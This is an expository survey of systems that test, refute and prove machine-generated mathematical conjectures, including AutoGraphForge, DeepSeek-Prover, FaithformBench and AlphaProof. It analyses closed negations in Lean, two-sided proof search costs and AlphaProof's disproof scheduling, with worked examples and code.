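*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) applies counterexample search to conjectures about graphs, which consist of vertices and edges that join pairs of them. The conjecture generator, Graffiti3, works from a table with one row per graph. The columns contain the graph's properties and its *invariants*, which are numbers such as its edge count. Graffiti3 proposes inequalities between invariants, often restricted to graphs with a certain property, that hold in every row they apply to. It also proposes rules of the form "every graph with these properties has that one".

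One of its conjectures states that in a *bipartite* graph, whose vertices form two groups with edges only between the groups, the edge-cover number is at most the annihilation number. The edge-cover number is the smallest number of edges that together touch every vertex. The annihilation number is the largest k for which the k smallest degrees (the number of edges at each vertex) add up to at most the total number of edges. In a path with four vertices, the two outer edges touch every vertex, so the edge-cover number is 2. The path has three edges, and its degrees are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The two smallest degrees add up to 2 and the three smallest to 4, so the annihilation number is also 2.

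Before testing a conjecture, AutoGraphForge checks whether it follows from a list of 559 known relations. The inequality for bipartite graphs passed this check, and AutoGraphForge then tested it on a fixed collection of 348,207 graphs. That collection contains all 273,192 connected graphs with two to nine vertices, 28,859 graphs from the public database House of Graphs, and 46,156 graphs from special families. If a conjecture holds for all of these, AutoGraphForge tests it on more graphs built from parametric patterns, such as two dense clusters joined by a path, and then on several kinds of random graphs.

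If no counterexample turns up, search algorithms try to construct one. They use a *margin*, which measures how badly a graph violates the conjecture. Here the margin is the edge-cover number minus the annihilation number, so any graph with a positive margin is a counterexample. Most of the algorithms add and remove edges to increase the margin. Early in the search, one of these, simulated annealing, often accepts changes that lower the margin so that it does not get stuck. Another method trains a neural network to choose edges, and another passes the problem to a constraint solver. The main run searched graphs with 10 to 100 vertices.

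The inequality passed all of these tests, and Pastorek then proved it by hand for graphs in which every vertex has an edge. The edge-cover number equals the number of vertices minus the largest number of edges that share no vertices. In a bipartite graph, that largest number equals the smallest number of vertices that touch every edge, so the edge-cover number is the size of the largest *independent set*, a set of vertices with no edges between them. Each edge has at most one end in such a set, so the degrees of the set's vertices add up to at most the number of edges. The annihilation number is therefore at least as large as the set.

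AutoGraphForge can also translate conjectures into Lean by replacing each invariant with a Lean definition. It skips conjectures that contain an invariant it has no definition for. It passes the translated statements to two neural provers and checks their proofs with Lean's kernel. By September 2026 Pastorek had tried this stage only on trivial statements, such as "the minimum degree is at most the maximum degree", and not yet on the surviving conjectures. The counterexamples depend on an ordinary program that calculates the invariants, so they are not Lean disproofs. Pastorek compared this program's values with those in House of Graphs for 2,500 graphs and found no mismatches.

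In a preliminary run with a single round, Graffiti3 produced 3,959 conjectures, and AutoGraphForge rejected 1,249 of them, or 32%:

| Source of the counterexample | Conjectures rejected |
|---|---|
| Extremal graph families | 865 |
| Random graphs | 217 |
| House of Graphs | 161 |
| Search algorithms | 6 |

Pastorek ran the search algorithms last, with their default settings, on the 2,716 conjectures that every test needing less compute had failed to refute. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform on their own, but it does support running the less demanding tests first.

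### Feeding counterexamples back to the generator

Randy Davila had proposed a similar loop in *The Optimist* (2024), with an "Optimist" program that makes conjectures and a "Pessimist" that looks for counterexamples. In AutoGraphForge, each counterexample becomes a new row in the generator's table, which is much smaller than the collection used for testing. The table began with 337 graphs and had grown to 2,860 by the start of the main run.

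Each graph can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its invariants. A conjectured linear inequality is true if all the points lie on one side of a boundary, and a counterexample is a point on the other side. Once the counterexample is in the table, the generator has to move or tilt the boundary, or restrict the conjecture to a class of graphs that excludes that graph.

Suppose the table contained only bipartite graphs and the generator proposed the inequality above for all graphs. A triangle is a counterexample, since its edge-cover number is 2 and its annihilation number is 1. Adding it to the table rules out this conjecture and the version for all graphs whose vertices have equal degrees, since the triangle is one of them. The generator might next propose that the edge-cover number is at most the annihilation number plus 1. This holds for one triangle but fails for a graph made of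 three separate triangles, where the numbers are 6 and 4. The gap grows without limit as more triangles are added, so no added constant makes the inequality true for all graphs, but the original inequality does hold for bipartite graphs.

For the main run, Pastorek divided 45 invariants among five independent jobs. Each job repeated the cycle until a round produced no new counterexamples. Together, the jobs added 2,928 graphs to their tables in the first round, 373 in the second, 55 in the third, 44 in the fourth and 25 after that. This decline means that the generator gradually stopped producing conjectures that these tests could reject, but the remaining conjectures could still be false. Pastorek did not run the generator without feedback for comparison, so the benefit of the feedback is hard to measure.

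The five jobs ended with 8,281 surviving conjectures. When Pastorek combined their results, counterexamples found in one job or another refuted 1,413 (17%) of the conjectures that had survived in other jobs. Another 346 were duplicates, which left 6,522. All five jobs had used the same fixed collection of graphs, so the new counterexamples probably came from random generation or the search algorithms. If so, counterexamples are useful well beyond the conjectures that led to them, and sharing them between jobs during the run would have helped.

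The repeated rounds took about 3,200 core-hours. The preliminary run and calculating the invariants of the 348,207 graphs together took more than twice that, but later runs can reuse the invariants.

### Generative Logic: from false sums to proved negations

*Generative Logic* (Sergeev, 2026) describes a system that generates conjectures by combining definitions and tries to prove them without a neural network. It tests the conjectures against small tables of facts that it must first prove.

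For arithmetic, a preliminary stage called the Incubator generates statements about the numbers 0 to 8. Some are false, such as 3 + 4 = 8. The prover assumes this statement, derives a contradiction, and so proves 3 + 4 ≠ 8. The negation joins the table of facts. The Incubator processed 2,035 conjectures across its arithmetic and summation batches and proved 1,462. A program that shares no code with the prover checked the proofs.

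The main filter then combines each new conjecture with these facts and looks for a contradiction. For example, the false conjecture "if a + b = c, then a · b = c" holds for a = b = 0 and for a = b = 2. But the table also contains 2 + 3 = 5, so the conjecture implies 2 · 3 = 5. This contradicts the known fact 2 · 3 = 6, so the filter rejects the conjecture. At this stage the system removes the conjecture without turning its negation into a theorem. The negations it keeps are about particular numbers, and they improve its tests rather than its conjecture generator.

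Sergeev acknowledges that the filter is incomplete, because passing it shows only that a conjecture is compatible with the facts tested. The false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime would pass, because the expression's smallest value, 41, is outside a table that stops at 8.

The filter can also reject a true conjecture. The Incubator proves statements such as "if 2 + 2 = x, then x = 4" and records them as 2 + 2 = 4, without proving that 2 + 2 has a value. This is harmless for addition, but a more complicated operation may have no value in some case. The "if" part is then never true, so the prover could establish the implication for any value and record a false fact. Incubator facts never enter the main proofs, so such an error could make the system miss a theorem but not prove a false statement.

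In the main arithmetic batch, the filter passed 172 of 1,002 conjectures in about four seconds. The prover proved 127 of them, seven in a stronger form, and left 45 open. In a batch on summation, the filter passed 80 of 673 conjectures, of which the prover proved 19 and left 61 open. The preliminary Incubator batches took 113 seconds in all, but the system can reuse their facts. Discarding false conjectures is worthwhile here because most candidates never reach the prover.

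### Whether survivors are true or only hard to test

Surviving a test makes a conjecture more likely to be true, provided the test rejects some false conjectures and no true ones. Suppose a share t of the conjectures is true and the test rejects a share c of the false ones. Among the survivors, the share of true conjectures is

t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c)).

If 20% of the conjectures are true at first and the test catches 90% of the false ones, 71% of the survivors are true. If it catches only half of the false ones, 33% are true. Repeating the same test will do little to remove the remaining false conjectures, because it has already missed them. Feedback also makes the catch rate c harder to estimate. As the generator learns to avoid conjectures that are easy to reject, the false ones it still proposes are harder to catch, so c falls from round to round.

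The results from Generative Logic are consistent with this. In arithmetic, 74% of the conjectures that passed the filter were proved, compared with 13% of all candidates. For summation, the shares were 24% and 3%. The rest are undecided.

Pastorek examined the 100 AutoGraphForge survivors that hold with equality for the most graphs. Of these, 49 were known results and three were redundant in other ways. The remaining 48 were not known to be trivial or false. These 100 are not a random sample, so the share of true conjectures among all 6,522 survivors could be quite different.

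Older generated conjectures show that those that survive testing can be either true or false. Ermelinda DeLaViña's program Graffiti.pc generated a long list of conjectures about graphs, called *Written on the Wall II*. *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (Ferudun, 2026) proves numbers 141, 142 and 143 in Lean. Ferudun also checked number 141, which dates from 2005, on all 995 connected graphs with two to seven vertices and found no violation.

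Conjecture 194 from the same list turned out to be false. It states that a connected graph has a path visiting every vertex exactly once if the size of its largest independent set exceeds a certain average by at most 1. This average is taken over all vertices, using the size of the largest independent set among each vertex's neighbours. *Formal Conjectures* listed the statement as open until August 2026, when it accepted a Lean disproof. Beeley (2026) explains the construction in *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194*.

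The counterexample has 18 vertices. Eleven of them are all joined to one another, and four more are joined to each of the eleven but not to each other. Each of the last three has a single edge, which joins it to a different one of these four. The largest independent set has four vertices. The neighbourhood values are 4 for each of the eleven vertices, 2, 2, 2 and 1 for the four, and 1 for each of the last three. They add up to 54, so the average is 3 and the hypothesis holds exactly. But the graph has no path that visits every vertex, because each of the three vertices with only one edge would have to be an end of the path, and a path has only two ends.

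The graph has 18 vertices, so a list of all graphs with up to nine vertices does not include it, although Beeley does not claim that it is the smallest counterexample. Random sampling would be unlikely to find it, because there are 2¹⁵³ (about 10⁴⁶) ways to choose the edges among 18 labelled vertices. The construction also shows why simple repairs to the conjecture fail. Replacing each hanging vertex with a larger cluster, and enlarging the central group to match, gives counterexamples in which every vertex has arbitrarily many edges. Beeley concludes that a corrected conjecture would have to restrict how parts of the graph hang from single vertices, because the average does not reflect this.

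## DeepSeek-Prover: searching for a proof and a disproof at the same time

Testing works only when a program can evaluate a statement at sample values. A prover can look for a disproof of any formal statement, with the same methods it uses to look for a proof. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that did this on a large scale. For each generated conjecture, the system searched for a proof and for a proof of the negation in parallel, and stopped both searches as soon as either succeeded.

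The Chinese company DeepSeek built the system around a seven-billion-parameter language model that writes whole proofs at once. The researchers collected 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions, mainly in algebra and number theory. The model translated these into Lean and tried to prove the translations. The researchers trained the model by expert iteration until it stopped improving.

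### Filters that let false statements through

Before the proof search, two filters removed unsuitable translations. For one, the model graded each statement on a five-step scale from "excellent" to "poor", and the researchers dropped everything graded "fair" or "poor". The grading instructions list relevance to current research, complexity, links to other fields, the needs of the community and innovativeness as criteria, but not truth.

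The other filter, *hypothesis rejection*, detects contradictory hypotheses by replacing a statement's conclusion with False and asking the model to prove the result. One translation contained the hypothesis that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. Setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1, so the model could prove False and the system discarded the statement. A statement with contradictory hypotheses is vacuously true, so this filter removes worthless true statements rather than false ones.

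The filters left 712,073 statements, and Xin and colleagues observed that at least 20% of them were still incorrect. They do not explain how they got this figure, but a high share is unsurprising because neither filter tests whether a statement is true. Published benchmarks also contain false statements. *Ground False*, a 2026 audit, examined 367 Lean statements from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, and found that 104 of them (28%) were false. Another 100 misrepresented their sources without being false.

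DeepSeek-Prover's second search, for a disproof, was meant to avoid using every allowed attempt on each false statement. Each search could make up to k attempts, but Xin and colleagues do not give the value of k. They added the proofs from both searches to the training data, so the negation of even a badly translated problem could still supply a theorem to train on.

With 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 46.3% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition mathematics. Xin and colleagues measured the contribution of some parts of the method. For example, a model trained on proofs of highly graded statements solved 42.6% of the test problems with 128 attempts, compared with 38.1% for a model trained on the same amount of low-graded data. They did not compare two-sided with one-sided search, so their results do not show how much computation the search for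 disproofs saved or whether the disproofs improved the model.

### Negating the conclusion or the whole statement

Xin and colleagues write the two goals as Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P. In the usual notation, Γ is the list of variables and hypotheses, P is the conclusion, and ⊢ means that P follows from Γ. On this reading, the second search keeps the variables and hypotheses and negates only the conclusion, so it tries to prove ∀ x, H x → ¬C x, which says that the conclusion fails whenever the hypotheses hold. For the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, the second goal would be that it is never prime. The claim is false at n = 40 and the second goal is false at n = 0, so neither has a proof. Both searches would use up their attempts and leave the claim undecided, although its closed negation, that n² + n + 41 is not always prime, has a three-line proof.

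The two forms of negation differ whenever the conclusion holds in some cases and fails in others, and also when the hypotheses contradict each other:

| Among the values that satisfy the hypotheses | Original statement | Negated conclusion | Closed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion always holds | True | False | False |
| The conclusion always fails | False | True | True |
| The conclusion sometimes holds and sometimes fails | False | False | True |
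| There are no such values | True | True | False |

Negating only the conclusion is enough for many competition problems, because their hypotheses determine a single answer. For example, if 2x = 10, then x must be 5, so the claim x = 6 is false. The method does not work for inequalities and identities that are false only for some values.

An example from the DeepSeek-Prover paper shows both difficulties. A 3 × 3 matrix has rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2), so its determinant is −a + 25b − 11c. The task is to prove that D² = 154, given that the determinant equals D for nonzero a, b and c. In the Lean translation, the hypothesis is that the determinant has the same value D for all nonzero a, b and c. This is impossible, since the determinant is 13 when all three numbers are 1 and 12 when a is 2 and the others are 1, and hypothesis rejection exposed the contradiction.

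Xin and colleagues then propose a corrected version, in which a, b and c are given nonzero numbers and D is defined as the determinant for those numbers. This version is also false, because a = b = c = 1 gives D² = 169 rather than 154. But a = 14 − √154 and b = c = 1 give D² = 154, so the claim that D² is never 154 is false too. A search for Γ ⊢ ¬P would therefore fail, while a proof of the closed negation needs only the case a = b = c = 1.

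When the hypotheses contradict each other, both Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P have proofs, because anything follows from a contradiction. The statement's label then depends on which search finishes first. Xin and colleagues write that proving either statement shows that the other is unprovable, but this holds only if the hypotheses are consistent. Hypothesis rejection makes the problem rarer but doesn't eliminate it, because the model can miss a contradiction during filtering and then find it during the proof search.

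When a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, its closed negation has no proof, assuming that Lean is consistent. The original statement counts as proved, which is correct but of little use for training. A system that uses closed negations therefore still needs to screen for contradictory hypotheses.

Xin and colleagues print Lean code for original statements and for hypothesis rejection, but not for a negated statement, so it is unclear which form DeepSeek-Prover used. Γ can also be read as the background library and P as the entire theorem, in which case ¬P is the closed negation and the system avoided both faults.

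Some later systems state the requirement explicitly. In *Maestro* (2026), which coordinates AI agents that write Lean proofs, one agent judges claimed refutations. It may certify a refutation only if Lean has accepted a proof of the exact negation or a countermodel that faithfully represents the problem. It must also note any proof that relies on inconsistent axioms.

### FaithformBench: two attempts on each side

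*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) uses closed negations to test models that translate mathematics into Lean. Its program separates each translated theorem into its parameters and its body and writes the negation as ¬(∀ x, P x), or negates the body directly if there are no parameters. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a successor of the 2024 model, gets two attempts to prove the statement and two to prove its negation. The result is "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive", with a separate category for translations that Lean can't read.

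The benchmark contains 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had judged free of errors. A language model altered each step to make it wrong, and three other model judgments rated an average of 97.8% of the alterations as successful. A faithful translator should turn a correct step into a true statement and a wrong step into a false one. If the prover refutes the translation of a correct step or proves the translation of a wrong one, that points to a translation error. A weak prover misses some of these errors but does not create false alarms, because Lean checks every verdict.

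One refuted translation came from a problem about the three roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1. The roots have product 1 and sum 0, and their cubes add up to 3. The translator Herald kept the condition abc = 1 but omitted the condition that the numbers are roots. The prover refuted the result with the values 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 and whose cubes add up to −1. A shortened version of the disproof, with the variables renamed, is

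```lean
theorem cubes_refuted :
    ¬ ∀ u v w : ℂ, u * v * w = 1 →
      u ^ 3 + v ^ 3 + w ^ 3 = 3 := by
  intro h
  have h' := h 1 (-1) (-1) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h'
```

Negating only the conclusion would not have worked, because u = v = w = 1 satisfies both the hypothesis and the conclusion.

Cornish and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned for translation and four general-purpose models. The prover refuted relatively few of the fine-tuned models' translations of correct steps, but it proved many of their translations of wrong steps. This was especially true of Goedel, which was also the best of the four at translating correct steps. The general-purpose models turned fewer wrong steps into provable statements.

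The proportions also depend on how the researchers introduce the errors. In a second run, they altered the steps with simple text rules, such as ones that change a number or an operator, instead of a language model. On the three hardest of the benchmark's four datasets, the share of Goedel's translations of wrong steps that were refuted fell by about 9 to 11 percentage points. The proved share rose by about the same amount, and the inconclusive share changed by at most 0.1 points. Across all four fine-tuned models, all datasets and all outcomes, the two runs differed by an average of 2.5 points.

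A low share of false statements therefore doesn't always mean the translation is good. One altered step assumes that 3ˣ = 5 for a real number x and concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, although the correct value is 45. The translator Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the Lean statement is vacuously true, and the prover proved it from the contradiction. FaithformBench counts this as an error because the step was known to be wrong before it was translated. A training system without that information would count the statement as a success.

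### When a second search saves attempts

Whether two-sided search saves computation depends mainly on how many statements are false and how many remain undecided. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each search can make 64 attempts, every attempt costs the same, and the prover proves every true statement and refutes every false one on attempt 8. Let f be the share of false statements. A search for proofs alone makes 8 attempts on each true statement and 64 on each false one, so its average cost is

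8(1 − f) + 64f = 8 + 56f.

A two-sided search stops after 16 attempts, 8 on each side, whether the statement is true or false. A one-sided search averages 8 + 56f attempts, where f is the fraction of statements that are false, so the two-sided search needs fewer attempts when f is above 1/7, or about 14%. If 20% of the statements are false, the one-sided search averages 19.2 attempts and the two-sided search uses 16, about 17% fewer. The averages are almost the same if each attempt on the provable side succeeds independently with probability 1/8, instead of success always coming on attempt 8.

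More generally, if success comes on attempt s out of a possible k, the threshold is s/(k − s). Raising the limit from 64 to 1,024 attempts lowers the threshold from 14% to 0.8%, because searching only for a proof wastes far more attempts on each false statement. If success comes on attempt 32 of 64, the threshold is 100%, and the second search never saves attempts.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the prover settles every statement. An undecided statement takes 64 attempts in a one-sided search and 128 in a two-sided one. If 20% of statements are false and refutable, the two-sided search no longer saves attempts once about 6% of all statements are undecided.

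The undecided share can be much larger. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, followed DeepSeek-Prover's approach on Lean-Workbook-Plus, a collection of about 82,000 machine-translated problems. They proved 10,880 statements (13.1%), refuted 3,195 (3.9%) and left 68,200 (83.0%) undecided. The undecided statements took 98.5% of the 21,364 CPU days, an average of 7.4 hours each, compared with 34 minutes for each settled statement.

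Wu and colleagues limited the waste by starting with at most 10 search steps and 50 seconds per problem. When they proved a statement or its negation, they removed both, then gradually raised the limits to 2,000 steps and an hour for the rest. Later they used a model to rank the remaining statements and continued only with the half that seemed easiest. About 23% of the statements they settled were false, which is close to Xin and colleagues' estimate. The share could be quite different among the undecided statements, because the statements the prover settled were the easiest.

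A system can also test statements before the search, or try the negation only after the search for a proof has failed. In the model, the latter costs 8 attempts for a true statement, 64 + 8 = 72 for a false one and 128 for an undecided one. The table gives the average number of attempts per statement, ignoring the cost of the test:

| Assumed statements | Proof only | Both at once | Negation after failure |
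|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false, none undecided | 13.6 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| 20% false, none undecided | 19.2 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| 20% false, 10% undecided | 24.8 | 27.2 | 32.8 |
| 20% false, a test first removes half of the false ones | 12.8 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| 3.9% false, 83.0% undecided, as in Lean-Workbook-Plus | 56.7 | 109.0 | 110.1 |

A quick test can make the second search not worth running. If 20% of statements are false at the start and the test catches half of the false ones, 11% of the remaining statements are false, which is below the threshold of 1/7. If it catches a third, searching for proofs alone takes the same amount of work as running both searches. But the false statements that pass the test may also be harder to refute, and the model does not include this effect.

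The two methods that can refute statements both make 128 attempts on each undecided statement, so the share of undecided statements doesn't affect which method needs fewer attempts. Trying the negation only after failing to prove the statement takes fewer attempts when fewer than one in eight of the settled statements are false.

These figures cover a single round of training. In later rounds, a system that looks only for proofs spends compute on the same false statements again, while a two-sided system has already removed them. If the search budget stays the same and no further statements become provable, two-sided search eventually uses less compute when refutable statements outnumber undecided ones. In Lean-Workbook-Plus they do not, so searching for disproofs there is worthwhile only if the disproofs themselves are useful.

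### Trying the negation only after failure

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs*, try to prove the negation last. Their system checks server software for applications such as banking or taxi services. Language models translate the program into Lean and write theorems about its intended behaviour. If the prover proves a theorem, that part of the program needs no further testing. If it proves the negation, the program has a bug, provided the translation and the theorem are accurate.

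The prover is DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model. It makes five attempts at each theorem and can revise each attempt up to eight times using Lean's error messages. The system negates the theorem only after all five attempts fail, and then looks for inputs that satisfy the hypotheses but violate the conclusion. For example, one theorem states that a login request returns an error if two accounts have the same phone number. If the program does not check for duplicates, a table with two such accounts can serve as a counterexample.

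This order makes sense when most of the theorems are true, as expected for working software. On four projects without deliberate bugs, the system proved 100 of 168 theorems about individual functions and 72 of 125 about database tables. The drawback is that when a theorem is true but too hard for the prover, searching for a disproof uses more compute without settling it. This was probably the case for most of the other 121 theorems, though Xu and colleagues did not run that search in this experiment.

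They tested the negations on versions of the projects with 11 deliberate bugs. They write that counterexamples exposed eight of these, but according to their stage-by-stage results, the proof search found only five. The system detected the other three of the eight earlier, when the faulty program made it impossible to write a theorem that matched the requirements. It missed the remaining three of the 11.

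For one of the five, only the proof search detected a problem. The faulty program calculated a customer's balance by adding everyone's transactions, so a deposit by another customer exposes the error. One of the missed bugs recorded withdrawals as positive amounts instead of negative. A single successful withdrawal would reveal this, so testing the theorem on sample inputs before the proof search might have caught it.

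The opposite order can be better when other proofs depend on a statement. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which one AI agent, the refuter, starts by assuming that a newly proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrong in scope. It looks for degenerate examples, errors at endpoints and missing conditions that a quantity is nonzero. Where possible, it writes the counterexample as Lean code, which the coordinating agent reruns before anyone changes the statement. The refuter is most useful when a statement is new and much later work will rely on it, because a false lemma can waste all the proofs built on it. The model above leaves out this waste because it treats every statement as independent.

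## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning from proofs and disproofs

AlphaProof is the largest documented system that trains on disproofs as well as proofs. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it in July 2024 as a program that proves or disproves candidate solutions by searching over proof steps in Lean, and Hubert and colleagues published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof makes one attempt at a time, which a scheduler randomly assigns to finding either a proof or a disproof, whereas DeepSeek-Prover searched for both in parallel.

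The prover combines a neural network of about three billion parameters with a tree search. The network takes the current Lean goal as input and produces a *policy*, which proposes tactics, and a *value*, which estimates how many tactics a proof still needs. The search follows a promising branch to its end, samples six new tactics there, runs them in Lean and updates its estimates along the branch. Each such pass is called a *simulation*, and an attempt's budget is the number of simulations it may use.

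### Turning a goal into its closed negation

A proof of a statement S in Lean is a term whose type is S. A disproof has a different type, S → False, so it does not fit where Lean expects a proof of S. Hubert and colleagues get around this with a custom tactic that uses a private axiom:

```lean
internal_true_if_false : (α → False) → α
```

The tactic first moves all local variables and hypotheses back into the statement. It then applies the axiom and simplifies the negated quantifiers. For the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, the goal changes as follows:

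```lean
n : ℕ ⊢ Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)               -- original goal
⊢ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)            -- variable moved back
⊢ (∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)) → False  -- axiom applied
⊢ ∃ n : ℕ, ¬ Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)          -- negation simplified
```

From here, AlphaProof runs an ordinary proof search with the same network. The tactic `use 40` supplies the counterexample and `norm_num` checks it. AlphaProof has no separate program for finding counterexamples, so the policy has to propose the number 40 as part of a tactic.

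The tactic produces the closed negation because it moves everything back before applying the axiom. If it applied the axiom while n was still a local variable, it would negate only the conclusion, as DeepSeek-Prover may have done.

The axiom is mathematically unsound because it makes every refutable statement true. If α is False, the premise is False → False, which has a trivial proof, so the axiom proves False and therefore everything else. Its purpose is to let the environment treat a disproof as a term of the original type, so that the kernel can check the rest of the argument. AlphaProof similarly uses another private axiom, `internalSorry`, to close unfinished goals temporarily while it checks a single tactic. Making an axiom private limits its visibility, which discourages other tactics from using it.

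Every proof and disproof then goes through an independent check. The standard Lean command-line tool runs on a file containing the complete theorem and its proof, and a custom command confirms that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A disproof that still relied on `internal_true_if_false` would fail this check, so the file presumably states the negation as a separate theorem, like `euler_prime_refuted` in the first section.

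*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open prover modelled on AlphaProof and shows why this last check is needed. The prover's original interface to Lean did not send every step to the kernel, and it accepted 12 invalid proofs that the prover found for benchmark problems. The paper prints one of them, which ordinary Lean rejects even though the theorem is true. Kripner and Straka fixed the interface and now also verify every proof as standalone Lean code. If AlphaProof accepted an invalid disproof, the error would last, because the scheduler never returns to a refuted statement.

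### Where the false statements come from

AlphaProof's training set contains 80 million machine translations and about 3,500 statements written by people. Hubert and colleagues kept several translations of each problem to make it more likely that at least one was correct. They report that the prover often settled the incorrect translations quickly, and that some of these were interesting problems in their own right.

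Experts found that the final translator correctly translated 60% of 50 olympiad problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. It did much better on olympiad algebra (81%) than on olympiad combinatorics (33%). AlphaProof had already briefly tried to prove or disprove each candidate translation, so the translator's raw output was probably worse. Some of the incorrect translations were still true statements.

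The prover also helped train the translator. For problems with an expert translation, a version of AlphaProof with a small compute budget tried to prove that the model's translation was equivalent to the expert's. The researchers added the successful examples to the translator's training data, which grew from about 7,000 examples to 70,000.

Problems of the form "find all n such that…" are another likely source of false statements. Lean needs a complete claim, so the pipeline collected plausible answers and inserted them into the translations. A wrong answer usually makes the statement false.

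### How the scheduler chooses statements

The scheduler, which Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker, chooses a statement, a task and a budget for each attempt. The task is to disprove the statement with probability 50%. The choice of statement depends on the results of earlier attempts, according to the weights that Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement:

| Status | Condition | Weight |
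|---|---|---|
| Interesting | Few or no attempts so far, or a mix of successes and failures | 1.0 |
| Undecided | Consistently unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | Proved in 12 consecutive attempts | 0.001 |
| Refuted | Disproved once | 0.0 |

If the scheduler samples in proportion to these weights, it picks an undecided statement a tenth as often as an interesting one and a fully proved statement a thousandth as often, and it never picks a refuted statement again. One disproof is enough to remove a statement, while a statement becomes almost inactive only after 12 proofs in a row.

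The Methods section bases a statement's status on "the last N attempts recorded for that problem" and does not mention separate records for proofs and disproofs. Half of the attempts at a true statement are disproof tasks, which must fail. If these failures go into the same record as the proof attempts, an easy theorem will seem to have mixed results and be classed as "interesting". It would count as fully proved only after 12 proof tasks in a row, which takes 2¹³ − 2 = 8,190 attempts on average with a fair coin. The fully proved category would be useful only if the scheduler ignored failed disproofs when counting the run, or stopped assigning disproof tasks once it had a proof.

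### How the budget grows

An attempt starts with a budget of 250 simulations. The scheduler multiplies this by 1.17 for each failure among the last N attempts, up to a limit of 16,000. After eight failures, the budget for the next attempt is

250 × 1.17⁸ ≈ 878 simulations.

The eight failed attempts use about 3,700 simulations in total. The budget reaches its limit after 27 failures if N is at least 27. The published settings do not include N.

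If AlphaProof refutes a false statement whenever it tries to, it makes an average of one failed proof attempt first, because each attempt has a 50% chance of being a disproof task. If failures in both directions raise the same budget, these proof attempts use about 300 simulations on average. The chance that the first eight attempts are all proof tasks is 1 in 256. A system without disproofs would use 3,700 simulations on the first eight attempts and then keep retrying the statement with larger budgets.

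Undecided statements can use more simulations than interesting ones despite their lower priority, because their budgets are larger. An undecided statement at the limit gets a tenth as many attempts as an interesting one, but each attempt may use 16,000 simulations instead of a few hundred. The following example uses invented numbers of statements and assumes a budget of 500 simulations for interesting statements, 16,000 for undecided ones and 250 for fully proved ones. It ignores the simulations saved when a search succeeds early.

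| Status | Number of statements | Share of attempts | Share of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 100 | 76.7% | 9.4% |
| Undecided | 300 | 23.0% | 90.5% |
| Fully proved | 400 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Refuted | 200 | 0% | 0% |

If the system could not refute the 200 false statements, they would remain undecided and take up about 38% of all simulations. However, to remove them, AlphaProof makes half of its attempts disproof tasks, which cannot succeed when the statement is true. In this example, removing the false statements would save less computation than the disproof attempts use, unless many of the 300 undecided statements were also false and refutable. This agrees with the model of two-sided search in the previous section. The case for attempting so many disproofs therefore depends partly on what the network learns from them.

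### What the network learns from a disproof

When a search succeeds, AlphaProof breaks the proof or disproof into pairs of a Lean goal and the tactic that the proof applied to it. The disproof for n² + n + 41 gives two pairs:

| Goal | Tactic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `∃ n : ℕ, ¬ Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)` | `use 40` | −2 |
| `¬ Nat.Prime (40 ^ 2 + 40 + 41)` | `norm_num` | −1 |

The policy learns to predict the tactic from the goal. The value learns to predict the total reward from that point on, which is −1 for each tactic, so a shorter proof has a higher value. If a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, the value counts only the longest branch. For example, a disproof of a conjecture with a hypothesis might use one tactic to choose the counterexample, one to split the remaining goal, one to check the hypothesis, and three to refute the conclusion. The disproof contains six tactics,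 but the value at the start is −5 because the branch that checks the hypothesis is not counted.

In each training batch, 90% of the pairs come from proofs and disproofs AlphaProof has found, and 10% come from human proofs in Mathlib. The main training phase has about a million steps of 4,096 pairs each, or about four billion pairs, counting repetitions. A disproof is a proof of the negated statement, and Hubert and colleagues do not describe training on disproofs any differently from other proofs.

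Failed attempts do not enter the training data. AlphaProof therefore cannot learn a wrong tactic from a false statement it never refutes, but it does use simulations on that statement that could have gone to others. Once it refutes a false statement, the scheduler drops it, so the statement contributes roughly one disproof, whereas a true statement with mixed results can contribute a new proof every time the prover succeeds. Dropping refuted statements limits the influence of false ones, especially those with trivial counterexamples such as n = 0, which could otherwise fill the training data with nearly identical disproofs.

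If a fifth of the 80 million statements were false, the share Xin and colleagues estimated for their own translations, AlphaProof could learn from up to 16 million disproofs, counting one per false statement. Many would give it practice in choosing a value that satisfies several conditions, a skill it also needs to prove that an object with certain properties exists.

Because failures are discarded, the network learns values only from goals that occur in finished proofs. It therefore learns to predict how long a proof is likely to be if one exists, but not how likely a goal is to be true. A false goal that resembles an easy theorem may get a high value, and the search will then keep exploring it until the estimates from deeper in the tree become worse. The proved and refuted statements would provide labels for training a separate model to predict truth, but Hubert and colleagues do not describe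 one.

### Progress during training

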